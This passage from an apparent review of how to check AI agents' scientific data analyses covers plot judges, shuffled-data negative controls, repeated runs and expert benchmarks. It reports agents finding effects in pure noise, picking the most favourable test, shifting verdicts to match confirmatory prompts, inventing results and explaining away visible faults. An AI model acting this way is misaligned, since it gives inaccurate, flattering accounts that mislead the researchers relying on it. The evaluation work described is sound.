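The judge rated only 15.7% of plots from the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, as free of errors. Another 28.5% had major errors, and in many of the remaining cases the code crashed or the plot had minor errors. These scores are from 2025, and current models would probably do better. Joseph and colleagues asked the astronomers what was wrong with the plots, and the astronomers often mentioned conventions, such as the direction of sky coordinates or of the brightness scale, on which brighter stars have smaller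 numbers. Other plots cut off part of the data or did not show faint features clearly. A general-purpose judge without the correct plot for comparison might not flag any of these problems.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (*ChartJudgeBench*, 2026) measured how often models accept a flawed copy of a chart and how often they reject a good one. They showed 26 models a reference chart and a copy that another model had made, and asked them to accept or reject the copy. Five experts had labelled 315 copies, about half of them as flawed. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate, at 75.6%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 74.3%, but the two tended to make opposite mistakes.

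| | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed copies that it rejected | 57.9% | 83.7% |
| Faithful copies that it rejected | 6.4% | 35.3% |
| Flawed share among accepted plots, if 40% are flawed at the start | 23% | 14% |

The last row is calculated from the formula for how often a result that passes a check is wrong. Out of 1,000 plots, GPT-5.2 would accept fewer flawed ones, but it would also reject 212 of the 600 good ones. Many open-weight models accepted nearly everything. LLaVA-Critic-R1, a model trained as a critic, rejected only 9.4% of the flawed copies. These models could compare each copy with a correct chart, and they would probably do worse without one.

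### When nobody has told the agent what to expect

*A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on work where they often have to decide for themselves what a good result looks like. The pipeline analyzes experiments in which biologists use light to change the activity of chosen neurons in fruit flies, film the flies and test whether their walking changes. Its seven stages include following each fly through the video, locating 21 points on its body, dividing its steps into phases and running the final statistics.

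The agents were Claude Code with Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4, and the Terminus-2 framework with each of these models. Each combination attempted every stage three times. For body tracking, agents had only the videos, with no correct examples and no score, while for tracking the 21 body points (keypoint tracking), they had labelled images and a numerical error measure with a target.

| | Body tracking | Keypoint tracking |
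|---|---|---|
| Trials that passed | 0 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Trials with several versions in which the last was worse than the first | 4 of 8 | 0 of 11 |
| Trials with several versions in which the agent did not submit its best | 6 of 8 | 2 of 11 |

The body-tracking agents were nowhere near passing. On a scale where 1 matches the tracker that scientists use, the best combination averaged 0.044. They didn't fail for lack of looking, since they viewed images more often in this stage than in any other. To find out why this helped so little, Horstmann and colleagues grouped the image views by the question the agent was trying to answer, and sorted each group into one of five outcomes:

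- **Improved:** the image exposed a fault, and the agent diagnosed and fixed it.
- **Neutral:** the agent used the image to confirm a correct result or get to know the data, and there was no fault to find.
- **Mistargeted:** the image could not answer the agent's question.
- **Latent miss:** the image showed a real fault, but the agent overlooked or misread it.
- **Dismissed:** the agent noticed the fault but explained it away as harmless.

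Mistargeted views, latent misses and dismissals together outnumbered improvements in every task where agents looked at images. (Terminus-2 agents viewed none, so these results come from Claude Code and Codex.)

In one latent miss, Claude Code was investigating why its model always put the fly's head at the same end of the picture, even after the agent had turned the picture round. It looked at two pictures, wrongly decided that the fly in the second pointed down, and confused the colours that marked the feet. It then edited its code based on this misreading.

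In another case, Codex tried to turn every fly upright before training a model on the pictures, but a bug in the rotation left the flies visibly tilted. The agent looked at a picture, blamed the tilt on the outline of the wings and changed how it detected the body. The next picture showed just as much tilt, but the agent judged it acceptable and went on to train the model. Horstmann and colleagues count this as a latent miss, although it comes close to a dismissal.

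The contrast between the two stages doesn't show that the missing score caused the failures, because following several flies that touch and overlap is hard in itself. Agents also did well at computing behavioural features, another stage without a score, where they had exact equations to follow. An earlier version of the keypoint task provides better evidence. It gave no measure of success, and the agents' solutions tended to be poor. After the researchers added the error measure and a target, agents began to check their progress against it. The researchers noticed this while designing the tasks and did not run a controlled comparison, but the task was the same before and after.

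People who knew what to look for did find errors by eye. Agents kept failing on certain experiments in the stage that converts positions from pixels to millimetres. When the researchers inspected these experiments, they found that their own reference solution had flipped the coordinates, which partly explained the agents' failures.

### Seeing what one expects to see

A vision model may also misread a plot because its expectations about the result are too strong. Altman and Couch (2026), in *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere*, describe bluffbench, a test in which an agent plots secretly altered data. In one example, larger diamonds in a well-known dataset cost less than smaller ones after the change. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never reported this, and instead reported that price rises with size, as it does in the original data.

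The models could read plots well enough. When the columns had neutral names such as x and y, they described 85% to 100% of the relationships correctly. Altman and Couch then had a separate copy of the model describe each plot without seeing the conversation, and told it to ignore the axis labels. Its descriptions were fairly accurate, but the main model usually doubted or ignored them and still reported what it expected.

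Newer models are fooled much less often. According to Posit (2026), the company where Altman and Couch work, the best score on the secretly altered datasets rose from 9%, for a model released in March 2025, to 73%, for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Some of this gain may come from models having seen or recognised the test, since its description is public. Posit estimates that a human data scientist would score close to 100%.

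The company then built a harder and more realistic test, bluffbench2, which it published in July 2026. The agent first carries out a few ordinary requests, such as loading a file and making a table. The next plot it makes contains a small irregularity of a kind found in real data, such as one caused by a stuck sensor, a bad merge, swapped columns or mixed units. In one example, someone filled in missing cholesterol values from one clinic using a fitted line, so a few points lie exactly on a straight line while most form a cloud.

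An agent gets a full point if it mentions the irregularity unprompted, half a point if it does so only when the user asks what it sees in the plot, and nothing otherwise. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash shared the top score of 16%. Since a detection earns at least half a point, even these models must have missed the irregularity in at least 68% of cases, despite being asked about the plot.

Posit attributes most of the misses to models failing to see the irregularities. When an irregularity was slightly more marked, such as a denser row of cholesterol points, models mentioned it consistently. If they had seen the subtler ones but judged them unimportant, they would have left out the more marked ones too. Agents sometimes added a fitted line to the plot without being asked, and were then much less likely to notice the irregularity. Posit reports no human scores for this test, and the irregularities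 are subtle, so we don't know how many a typical analyst would catch.

Models have improved at reading charts since then. On Chartography, Surge AI's test of specialised professional charts, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 45%, GPT-6 Astra 71% and Gemini 4 Argon 71.6%. But this progress may not fully carry over to the task Posit's agents faced, because they had to notice a problem that nobody had mentioned, whereas models taking a chart-reading test are told what to look for.

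### Asking about a particular figure

*When Figures Disagree with Text* (2026) tested six models on 31 manuscripts in which a figure contradicts the written claims. The models diagnosed far more of the contradictions when the researchers named the figure to check, but a general instruction to check for consistency didn't help. In 20 of the manuscripts, the contradiction existed only in the drawing, and models that received the text alone diagnosed none of these. The sample is small, and the model that graded the answers was somewhat lenient. Still, a team would probably do better to ask a specific question about each figure than to tell a reviewer to "check the figures".

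Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RoSci*, tested whether models detect faults in scientific questions before answering them. In one question, the picture shows a block labelled 10 kg, while the text gives its mass as 100 kg. A model may use one of the numbers to compute a force instead of pointing out the conflict. The benchmark has 1,220 faulty questions, some with errors or contradictions and others missing essential information.

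Human experts scored 98.9 out of 100, and the best of 20 models, Claude 4 Sonnet, scored 32. On contradictions between text and image, the experts scored 98.6 and the best model 41.4. The researchers then built an agent that lists what the text says and what the image shows, checks the lists for conflicts and gaps, and then decides whether to answer, ask for clarification or refuse. This raised GPT-5's overall score from 21.2 to 44.8.

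The models still missed more than half of the available points, and most of them date from 2025. Every question in the benchmark is flawed, so the results don't measure how often the agent would object to a sound question. The researchers also tuned the agent's thresholds on a fifth of the same benchmark, which may make it look slightly better than it is.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) reports a related weakness with medical images. Models often accepted wrong answers when checking them, and a model that checked its own answers tended to repeat its errors. The paper proposes making the checker find a visible detail that would differ if the answer were wrong, measure it, and base the verdict on that measurement. This reduced false approvals considerably. CMBAgent's rubric applies much the same principle when it gives a peak's expected position and height, but somebody has to know which detail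 would reveal a wrong result.

### Errors that a plot reveals and errors that it hides

Even a vision model that reads plots perfectly can only find errors that change the plot. Whether an error changes the plot depends on the kind of error and on what the agent chose to show.

| Error | Can a careful reader see it? |
|---|---|
| One of ten stations reports in Fahrenheit | Yes, if the plot shows each station; no, if it shows only the mean |
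| The whole dataset is in the wrong unit | Only from the numbers on the axis, because the curve keeps its shape |
| An extra factor varies along the axis, as in the power spectrum | Yes, if the reader knows the usual shape |
| A merge pairs every row with every other row | Often, because the points form a regular grid |
| Some rows appear twice | No, because the copies lie on top of each other |
| The agent dropped stations where a value was zero | Seldom, because nothing marks the missing points |
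| Several samples from one station count as independent | No, unless colours or symbols mark the stations |
| The agent invented the data | No, if they look realistic |

A final figure is often the worst place to look for errors, because averaging and filtering have already removed the evidence. When agents ran the whole fly pipeline, they detected only 1 of the 48 fly lines in which the light had a significant effect, but a chart with no significant differences looks normal.

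Some visible errors are also too small for current models to measure. In *VIALS* (2026), a benchmark of figures from the life sciences, miscounting things such as cells or bands was the most common error for every model, at 28% to 42% of the total. Misapplied scientific principles accounted for only 2% to 6%. A vision model is probably the wrong tool for finding an error that changes a bar by 3%, so a program should compare the numbers instead.

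Plots are most useful when a correct number gives a misleading impression. The four small datasets in Anscombe's quartet, for example, have nearly the same means and correlation but completely different shapes, and in one of them the correlation comes from a single point. *Do the Numbers Match the Plot?* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent built around this idea. For each important statistic, the agent names a feature of the data that could make the usual interpretation too broad, such as an extreme point, a skewed distribution or a small subgroup. It then draws a plot that would reveal that feature and decides whether to keep, qualify or reconsider the interpretation.

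This deals with the choice of plot, which a critic of finished figures can't influence. How well it works is unclear. GPT-5.1 gave 93% of the agent's 87 reports full marks for comparing statistics with plots, but it had also written the reports, and no human checked whether the interpretations were right. The agent also can't run a new calculation when it finds something unexpected.

For some irregularities, a calculation is a better check than a plot. Suppose that 100 of the cholesterol values were measured and that someone filled in 20 more from a straight line fitted to those 100. Adding points that lie exactly on a least-squares line doesn't change its slope. But if the 20 patients are spread along the horizontal axis like the others, the slope's standard error falls by about 17%, so the result looks more certain although nobody has measured anything new. The 20 added points can be easy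 to miss on a plot, but a program that refits the line would find that they lie exactly on it, apart from rounding.

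## Experiments on the data: noise, negative controls and repeated analyses

A program can run many checks on the data themselves, such as refitting a line, without reading the agent's text, looking at its plots or having the right answer to the scientist's question. It can test whether the data meet the assumptions of the agent's statistical method. It can shuffle the data to remove any effect and check whether the agent still reports one, or add an effect of known size and check whether the agent finds it. It can also make the agent repeat the analysis many times with changes that should make no difference.

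### Does the method suit the data?

Statistical software usually applies a method whether or not the data suit it. Suppose nine measurements form a square grid, with x values of 1, 2 and 3 each paired with y values of 1, 2 and 3. The correlation between x and y is zero. Adding a tenth measurement at x = 20 and y = 20 raises the ordinary (Pearson) correlation to 0.98, with a p-value below one in a million. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there is no real relationship.) That p-value assumes that the values roughly follow a bell curve, which they don't with such an extreme point. Spearman's correlation is only 0.29, with a p-value of about 0.4, because it uses ranks instead of values, so the tenth point counts only as the largest, however far out it lies.

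*Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that found a problem in cancer data but did not change its analysis. GPT-5.4 was testing whether the number of mutations in a tumour is related to the share of cancer cells in the sample. It noticed a few extreme points but still used linear regression, and reported a highly significant relationship that a rank-based test does not support. Agents therefore need to act on the results of their assumption checks.

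Miao and colleagues built P-Bench, a set of 425 tasks from published studies and teaching materials in economics, biology and medicine. The agent gets a question and a dataset, chooses a test, and reports a p-value and a conclusion. Some datasets contain traps such as outliers, unequal variance or clustered observations, like the jellyfish samples that came from the same station. The 222 hard tasks need a more demanding method or have a deliberate fault in the data.

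The benchmark has two scores. The lenient one requires only the right conclusion, and the strict one also requires a p-value close to the reference. Miao and colleagues convert each p-value to z = Φ⁻¹(1 − p/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and require the two z-values to differ by less than 0.5. If the reference is p = 0.04, a p-value meets the strict standard if it is between about 0.011 and the significance threshold of 0.05.

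| | GPT-5.4 | Fisher-R1-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks, right conclusion | 92.9% | 87.4% |
| Easy tasks, right conclusion and close p-value | 64.7% | 64.2% |
| Hard tasks, right conclusion | 58.3% | 65.8% |
| Hard tasks, right conclusion and close p-value | 30.5% | 33.0% |

GPT-5.4 reached the right conclusion on 58.3% of the hard tasks, which is not much better than guessing between two possible answers, and about half of those right conclusions came with a p-value far from the reference. Some of those p-values may be defensible, since Miao and colleagues acknowledge that several methods can suit the same question, so the strict score probably understates how often the analysis was sound.

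Fisher-R1-14B is a small open-weight model trained on simulated tasks. The program that generated each dataset also ran the appropriate test on it, so the training could reward p-values close to the right one. With this training, the model matched or slightly beat GPT-5.4 on the hard tasks, but not on the easy ones. A smaller version of Fisher-R1 met the strict standard on 57.2% of the tasks with clean data but on only 23.1% of those with a deliberate fault in the data. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, so current models would probably do better than it did. P-Bench tests one hypothesis at a time, so it can't show whether an agent accounts for having run many tests.

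### Shuffling the effect away

If a program shuffles each column of a table independently, every column keeps its values, but any relationship between the columns disappears, apart from chance associations. The shuffled table is a negative control, because the right answer for it is "no effect" whatever the answer for the real data.

In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski describes an informal test in which Claude received a dataset of pure noise. Claude produced several spurious findings, each with a plausible explanation and some with convincing graphs.

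A single false finding doesn't show that an agent is unreliable. At the usual threshold of 0.05, one test in 20 comes out significant on noise even if the analyst does everything right. With ten independent tests, the chance of at least one significant result rises to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. To judge an agent, we need to know how often it reports an effect across many shuffled datasets, and how those answers differ from the ones it gives on the real data.

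### 2,200 runs on eleven datasets

In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's Codex with the model GPT-5.2-Codex on 11 datasets from published research, each with a yes/no question. The agent analysed every dataset 100 times with the real data and, for comparison, 100 times with shuffled data. It answered each time with a score from 0 (a strong "no") to 100 (a strong "yes").

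Each run also included one of five changes that should not affect the answer, much like the metamorphic relations that testers use for ordinary programs:

- extra columns that have nothing to do with the question
- neutral column names such as "feature1"
- the original column names in a different order
- a statement that the answer is probably "yes"
- a statement that the answer is probably "no"

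If the names are reordered, an analyst who trusts the labels will analyse the wrong columns. This probably made little difference, though, because the type of change explained less than 6% of the variation in scores in every dataset.

Rewolinski and colleagues then applied two checks. The Yes check tests whether the agent's average score on the real data is above 50. It uses a bootstrap, in which a program draws 100 scores at random from the 100 real-data scores, allowing repeats, and takes their mean. It does this 10,000 times, and the p-value is essentially the share of these means that are 50 or lower. A dataset passes if the p-value is below 0.05.

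The Overlap check tests whether the agent responds differently to real data than to noise. It uses the overlap coefficient

OVL = ∫ min(f_alt(x), f_null(x)) dx,

where f_alt is the smoothed distribution of scores on the real data and f_null is the one on the shuffled data. The coefficient is 0 if the distributions don't overlap and 1 if they are identical. For example, if the scores on shuffled data were spread evenly from 0 to 40 and those on real data from 30 to 70, each distribution would have a height of 1/40. They would overlap for 10 points, so OVL would be 10/40 = 0.25. A dataset passes if OVL is below 0.2, which this example would narrowly fail.

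| Question | Mean score, shuffled | Mean score, real | OVL | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does an instructor's beauty affect student ratings? | 7.2 | 69.9 | 0.00 | Both |
| Do humans lose more teeth than other primates? | 26.5 | 93.9 | 0.02 | Both |
| Do darker-skinned soccer players get more red cards? | 23.2 | 64.3 | 0.05 | Both |
| Do age, sex and help affect how well chimpanzees crack nuts? | 30.4 | 70.0 | 0.07 | Both |
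| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 29.8 | 53.5 | 0.10 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 17.3 | 55.8 | 0.28 | Yes check only |
| Do group size and location affect which monkeys win a contest? | 24.5 | 29.9 | 0.54 | Neither |
| Do people prepare less for hurricanes with feminine names? | 21.1 | 27.6 | 0.55 | Neither |
| Does a simplified page layout help dyslexic readers read faster? | 24.6 | 21.4 | 0.68 | Neither |
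| Do people with children have fewer affairs? | 30.5 | 20.5 | 0.75 | Neither |
| Do culture and age affect whether children follow the majority? | 31.9 | 34.5 | 0.84 | Neither |

### What "six of eleven" means

Rewolinski and colleagues report that a "yes" is not well supported in six of the 11 datasets. In five of those six, the agent's average was well below 50, so it mostly answered "no", which is consistent with the checks. The school question was the only one of the six where it leaned towards "yes" without clearly separating the real data from noise.

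The six datasets matter more to someone who runs the agent once, because all 11 produced a "yes" in at least one run. A "yes" must have been rare for some questions, such as the hurricane question, where a score of 50 was about two and a half standard deviations above the average.

The school question may not have a clear answer. The agent's scores on the real data varied widely, with a standard deviation of 19.9, perhaps because the result depends on which other differences between schools the analyst adjusts for. The threshold of 0.2 is also a choice, and this dataset would have passed at 0.3.

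The Yes check also depends on the number of runs. On the mortgage question, the scores had a standard deviation of 16.4, so the average of 53.5 over 100 runs has a standard error of about 1.6 points and is about two standard errors above 50. With the same average and spread, 25 runs would not have been enough to pass, while 400 runs would have produced a tiny p-value. The p-value therefore measures how certain we can be of the agent's average answer, not the strength of the evidence in the mortgage data.

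Both checks detect only unsupported positive answers. If an agent overlooks a real effect in every run, its scores will be low on both real and shuffled data. The dataset will fail both checks, and the user will probably conclude that there is nothing to find.

### How the agent found effects in noise

Rewolinski and colleagues read the reports in which the agent answered "yes" on shuffled data and found two main mistakes. One was that the agent sometimes misunderstood p-values. On the question about affairs, it calculated p-values of 0.78 and 0.87, which give no evidence of an effect, but still gave a score of 80.

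In other runs the agent tried several tests and based its answer on the most favourable one. On the question about children and majorities, neither of its two models showed an effect of age, and one showed no differences between the eight places where the children lived. The other model did show some differences between places, with the smallest p-value about 0.006, and the agent gave a score of 70. The two models together contain about 16 p-values. If these were independent, the smallest would be this low in about 9% of shuffled datasets, so the result is much less remarkable than a p-value of 0.006 from a single test.

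### How many repeats are enough?

For eight of the 11 datasets, five to ten runs usually gave the same verdict as the full 100. The school question needed about 50 runs before even half of the smaller samples agreed with the full result, and the mortgage question needed nearly all 100. Very small samples can give misleadingly low p-values. If an agent runs three times and happens to score above 50 each time, every bootstrap mean is above 50 too, and the p-value is about 0.0001.

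Judging from one analysis how stable its result is would take much less computation than repeating the analysis many times. Rewolinski and colleagues had a second agent, using the same model, read each analysis and its code and estimate how many of 100 slightly different repeats would give a higher score. The correlation between these estimates and what actually happened was 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data. Most estimates were between 30 and 70, whatever the analysis.

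This test is hard for the reviewer in some cases. On the question about instructors, the real-data scores had a standard deviation of only 3.5 points, so whether a repeat scored slightly higher or lower was mostly luck. An agent might do better if it only had to predict how much the scores would vary. Still, a confidence estimate that is least informative on pure noise is of little use for detecting false findings.

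### Adding a signal of known strength

An agent that answers "no" to everything would never report an effect in noise, so negative controls need a counterpart that tests whether the agent can find a real effect. Rewolinski and colleagues made one by fitting a linear regression to each dataset and using its predictions, Ŷ, as the signal. They replaced the real outcome with Ŷ plus random noise. For the signal to explain a share q of the variation, the noise needs the variance

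σ² = Var(Ŷ) × (1 − q) / q.

For example, if the predictions have a variance of 1, the signal explains 10% of the variation when the noise has a variance of 9, and 1% when the noise has a variance of 99.

With no signal, all 11 datasets failed both checks. As the signal became stronger, the agent's scores mostly rose and overlapped less with its scores on shuffled data. On two questions the scores fell, correctly, because the signal ran in the opposite direction to the relationship in the question. The agent can therefore detect signals of this kind, but they came from a linear regression, the type of model an agent is likely to try first. The test doesn't show whether the agent would find an effect with a threshold, a delay or a seasonal cycle.

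The same method can test whether an effect is large enough to matter. When Rewolinski and colleagues replaced the pure-noise comparison with data containing a 1% signal, the soccer and mortgage datasets no longer passed. An effect this small can be statistically significant in a large dataset, and the agent tended to answer "yes" to it.

### Errors that survive every rerun

Rewolinski and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can reach a stable but biased conclusion. In the fjord example, suppose a research ship visited in February during the 1990s and in October in recent years, and the deep water holds less oxygen every October. An agent that ignores the season will find a decline in every run on the real data and none when a program shuffles all the columns. The result passes both checks even if the oxygen has not changed since the 1990s. The same happens if the recent files use a different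 unit and the agent doesn't notice.

The result on whether instructors' beauty affects their ratings has a related weakness. It passed both checks almost perfectly, and Rewolinski and colleagues consider it reasonable for a practitioner to trust such a conclusion. But the checks show only that the agent consistently finds a relationship that is absent from shuffled data, and some other difference between instructors could produce that relationship.

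Shuffling the years only among measurements from the same month would reveal the problem in the fjord example. The February measurements would still all have early years and the October ones late years, so an agent that ignores the season would report a decline in the shuffled data too. As with the Fahrenheit station, somebody has to think of the right test. Rewolinski and colleagues list shuffles that preserve more of the data's structure as future work.

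### One dataset, many analysts

Repeating an analysis can also show how much the result depends on the analyst's choices. In the study of soccer referees by Silberzahn and colleagues (2018), 29 human teams split 20 to nine, and their results were only weakly related to their earlier beliefs about the answer. This suggests that the split came mainly from reasonable differences in method.

Rewolinski and colleagues had three data scientists score the 29 reports on the same scale as the agent's answers. Of the human analyses, 76% scored above 50, compared with 86% of the agent's. The human scores were spread fairly evenly, while the agent's clustered around 70 and 40. Reruns of one agent may therefore cover only part of the range of defensible analyses.

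Studies of this kind may make research look more fragile than it is, because their organisers tend to pick questions with no agreed method. Brodeur et al. (2026) reanalysed 110 articles from leading economics and political science journals. Of the statistically significant estimates, 72% remained significant in the same direction, and the median effect was 99% of the published size. These journals require researchers to share data and code, so results in other fields may hold up less well.

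Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, gave 150 Claude Code agents the same ten years of trading data for a fund that tracks the American stock market. One question asked whether daily trading volume had changed, but didn't define "volume". Ninety agents measured it in dollars and found growth of about 6.1% a year, while 60 counted shares and found a decline of about 4.6%. Both results can be true, because a rise in the share price of about 11% a year would account for the difference. When another question defined its measure precisely, all 150 agents found a change in the same direction.

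The choice of measure also depended on the model. To test whether prices had become more efficient, 87% of the Sonnet 4.6 agents chose autocorrelation, while all the Opus 4.6 agents chose the variance ratio. If a user ran only Opus, all the agents would agree on a method, but their agreement would reflect the choice of model rather than the merits of the method.

Gao and Xiao then gave each agent written reviews from two other agents, which barely changed the spread of results. Showing the agents the five highest-rated reports had a much larger effect. Among agents using the same type of measure, the spread often fell by 80% to 99%, and 62 of the 87 agents that had used autocorrelation switched to the variance ratio. Gao and Xiao call this imitation. If agents read one another's work before a team compares their results, their agreement may therefore not be evidence that the results are correct.

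The whole experiment cost $1,558, while Gao and Xiao estimate that the labour in a comparable study with 164 human teams cost about $2.7 million. Reanalysis is now cheap enough to apply to entire journals. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran automatic checks on 4,452 published sets of data and code and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. One discrepancy anywhere is enough for a flag, so this does not mean that 78% of the articles are wrong. Brodeur et al. found that more than 85% of published claims could be reproduced.

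It is less clear what to conclude from a large collection of analyses, a problem that *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026) raises. If 60% of the analyses support a claim, that doesn't mean the claim has a 60% chance of being true, because the percentage depends on which analyses are in the collection, and they may all share the same mistake. The spread of results is more useful for finding out which choices matter. Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts the documented method of one human team from the soccer study. The AI analysts' estimates clustered around the team's own, so the choices the team had not documented made little difference.

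### Do agents p-hack?

P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. An agent can do this in minutes, and the final report may include only the analysis that worked.

*Inference after coding agents* (2026) had agents repeat Card and Krueger's well-known study of the minimum wage and employment on samples of its data. The reported p-values clustered just below 0.05, which would not normally happen with honest analyses. This was mostly because the agents had searched among alternatives to the original analysis, such as different measures of employment. Claude explicitly refused to pick the most compelling finding. However, it mentioned the original paper in 18.7% of its logs, while GPT-6.1 Sol never did, so Claude may have behaved differently partly because it recognised the data. The paper warns that the result does not show that Claude is resistant to this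 kind of selection.

According to Rewolinski and colleagues, *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (Asher and colleagues, 2026) shows that guardrails are necessary to stop people from using language models to p-hack. Bertran and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that models may adapt their conclusions to what a researcher seems to want. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) warns that this tendency, called sycophancy, could let cues in a prompt shape a result that should come from the data.

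Bertran and colleagues ran AI analysts 4,946 times on three datasets, with four models and five sets of instructions. Telling an analyst that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference, but encouraging it to search for supporting results made a large one. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most aggressive instructions than under the most sceptical, depending on the dataset.

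A separate AI auditor read the full record of each run and rejected those with invalid methods or invented results. It rejected 23% of the runs with neutral instructions and 57% of those with the most aggressive ones. Removing these runs narrowed the gap between the two groups' conclusions but didn't close it, because some of the analyses that reached the desired answer were individually defensible. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four analysts. It rejected Sonnet's runs least often (18%), either because Sonnet did better work or because the auditor missed mistakes it would have made itself.

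Pressure can also change the conclusion without changing the statistics. *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an experiment in which a confirmatory prompt raised the share of verdicts supporting a hypothesis from 10% to 90%. The agent ran the same analysis but left out some of the rules for judging the results. In another experiment, a confirmatory prompt raised Codex's accuracy on reproducible results from 62.1% to 74.1% but lowered its detection of irreproducible ones from 90% to 60%. The prompt seems to have made the agent more lenient, not better at distinguishing reproducible results from irreproducible ones.

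Having a human approve each choice may not provide much protection. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 practitioners of causal inference analyse data with an AI agent. For each of four decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The practitioners chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. Only 15% mentioned the agent when they explained their choices. Following the agent wasn't a mistake, since either option was defensible, but if two experts follow agents with the same preference, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

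### Trying to break the claim

Fa and Culjak doubt that reanalysing the same data can settle a claim. They would treat an agent's findings as hypotheses until they have survived experiments designed to prove them wrong. For studies that rely on existing data, they propose that every result come with the agent's best attempt to refute it. Authors would submit code that runs, and reviewers would use their own agents to try to refute the main claim.

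Their evidence is the pair of agents that reached opposite conclusions about vitamin D and depression, but the agents' instructions make this result less striking. The first agent had to use the survey's weights, which correct for the way it selected people, and to adjust for income, education and several other factors. The second had to ignore the survey design and adjust for little more than age and sex. Both were allowed to try another method if they did not get the desired result. The second analysis would fail a check of assumptions, so the two analyses were not equally good. The example still shows how easily someone can produce a respectable-looking analysis for either side.

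The argument from cost is the most persuasive part of the proposal. Researchers have always known that they should try to refute their own claims, but they preferred to spend the time on their next paper. If an agent can produce an analysis for a few dollars, it can attempt a refutation for about the same amount, so researchers have less excuse for leaving it out.

Agents have made it cheap to reanalyse existing data, but not to collect new data. An agent can design an experiment in minutes, but somebody still has to pay for a laboratory, patients or a research ship to run it. POPPER, which Fa and Culjak cite as proof that automated falsification is feasible, tests hypotheses only against existing databases. They expect automated laboratories to close this gap eventually. That is plausible for chemistry and cell biology but not for the study of past climates or extinct species, because nobody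 can go back and take a missing measurement, such as the oxygen level in a fjord in 1990.

Researchers in such fields can still test a claim on data that weren't used to produce it. They can check its predictions in a neighbouring fjord, set aside some years of data before the analysis begins, or wait for next year's measurements. These tests are usually weaker than a controlled experiment, because the researcher can't choose which conditions vary. But if only experiments counted, much of astronomy, geology and epidemiology would never get beyond hypotheses.

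Attempts to refute a claim also need a controlled error rate, or they become p-hacking in the other direction. If an agent runs 20 independent tests of a true claim, each with a 5% chance of wrongly contradicting it, the claim has only about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of passing them all. An agent told to refute a result will therefore often wrongly reject a correct one, unless somebody fixes the tests in advance and corrects for the number of tests.

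The choice of test matters more than the number of tests. For the fjord where early visits were in February and recent ones in October, no reanalysis by any number of agents can separate a decline from the effect of the season, but going back in February for a few years could.

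## Tests against expert solutions: how analyses fail in particular fields

In this kind of test, an expert analyses a dataset, and an agent then gets the same question and data without the expert's solution. A scorer compares the two results. The agent submits its result only after finishing whatever checks it has, so any real error the scorer finds is one that those checks missed and that builders' logs can't show.

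### Astrophysics with and without the manual

Rawat and Flek (2026), in *Plausible but Wrong*, tested CMBAgent, the cosmology system with the plot judge, on 14 computation tasks and four inference tasks. In each computation task, the system had to calculate a curve with the program CAMB and save it to a file. The score depends on three things:

- **Execution:** the file must have at least two columns of numbers and cover at least 95% of the reference curve's range and number of points. Otherwise the score is zero.
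- **Parameter accuracy:** a program reads the agent's code and compares each cosmological setting with the expert's. A missing setting counts as completely wrong, and the most important settings have double weight.
- **Numerical accuracy:** this measures how closely the curve matches the reference. It combines the typical error (20%), the average percentage difference (30%) and a concordance coefficient (50%), which falls if the curve has the wrong shape, height or scale.

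The final score is parameter accuracy times numerical accuracy, so a very inaccurate curve scores close to zero even if all the settings were right. Rawat and Flek also sort runs into four outcomes: code failure, wrong parameters (parameter accuracy below 0.5), wrong computation (adequate parameters but numerical accuracy below 0.5), and correct (both at least 0.5).

The threshold for "correct" is low. If a reference curve has only positive values and its mean equals its standard deviation, a copy that is 50% too high everywhere scores 0.6 for percentage difference and 0.86 for concordance, so its numerical accuracy is at least 0.61. A run that produced this copy would count as correct if it also had the right parameters.

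CMBAgent scored 0.85 on average with CAMB's documentation and 0.15 without it. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, scored about 0 when it wrote the code alone in a single attempt. The abstract compares 0.85 with "≈ 0" but reports a roughly sixfold improvement, which must instead come from comparing CMBAgent with and without the documentation (0.85/0.15 ≈ 5.7). According to the paper's conclusion, all three systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, and current models would probably need the documentation less.

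The systems also failed in different ways. When GPT-4o-mini worked alone, its code failed in about 91% of runs. CMBAgent without documentation could revise its work for up to 50 rounds, and only 38% of its runs ended without a valid file, but about 47% produced a wrong curve from adequate parameters. The chance to revise probably turned many crashes into wrong results that raised no error, as it did with the hydrology scripts.

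Even with documentation, CMBAgent scored only 0.09 and 0.02 on two tasks, so it must have averaged about 0.98 on the other 12. In one of the two, most runs omitted the setting that makes CAMB return the raw power C_ℓ. CAMB returned ℓ(ℓ + 1)C_ℓ/2π instead, and the curve came out about 100,000 times too high. The same factor caused the error that CMBAgent's plot judge caught. In the other task, the agent correctly calculated an efficiency for each angular scale but then replaced all the values with their average, producing a flat line, which has a concordance of zero with any curve. The documentation didn't help because it doesn't specify which units these tasks need or what to do with CAMB's output.

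### Why supernovae alone can't fix the Hubble constant

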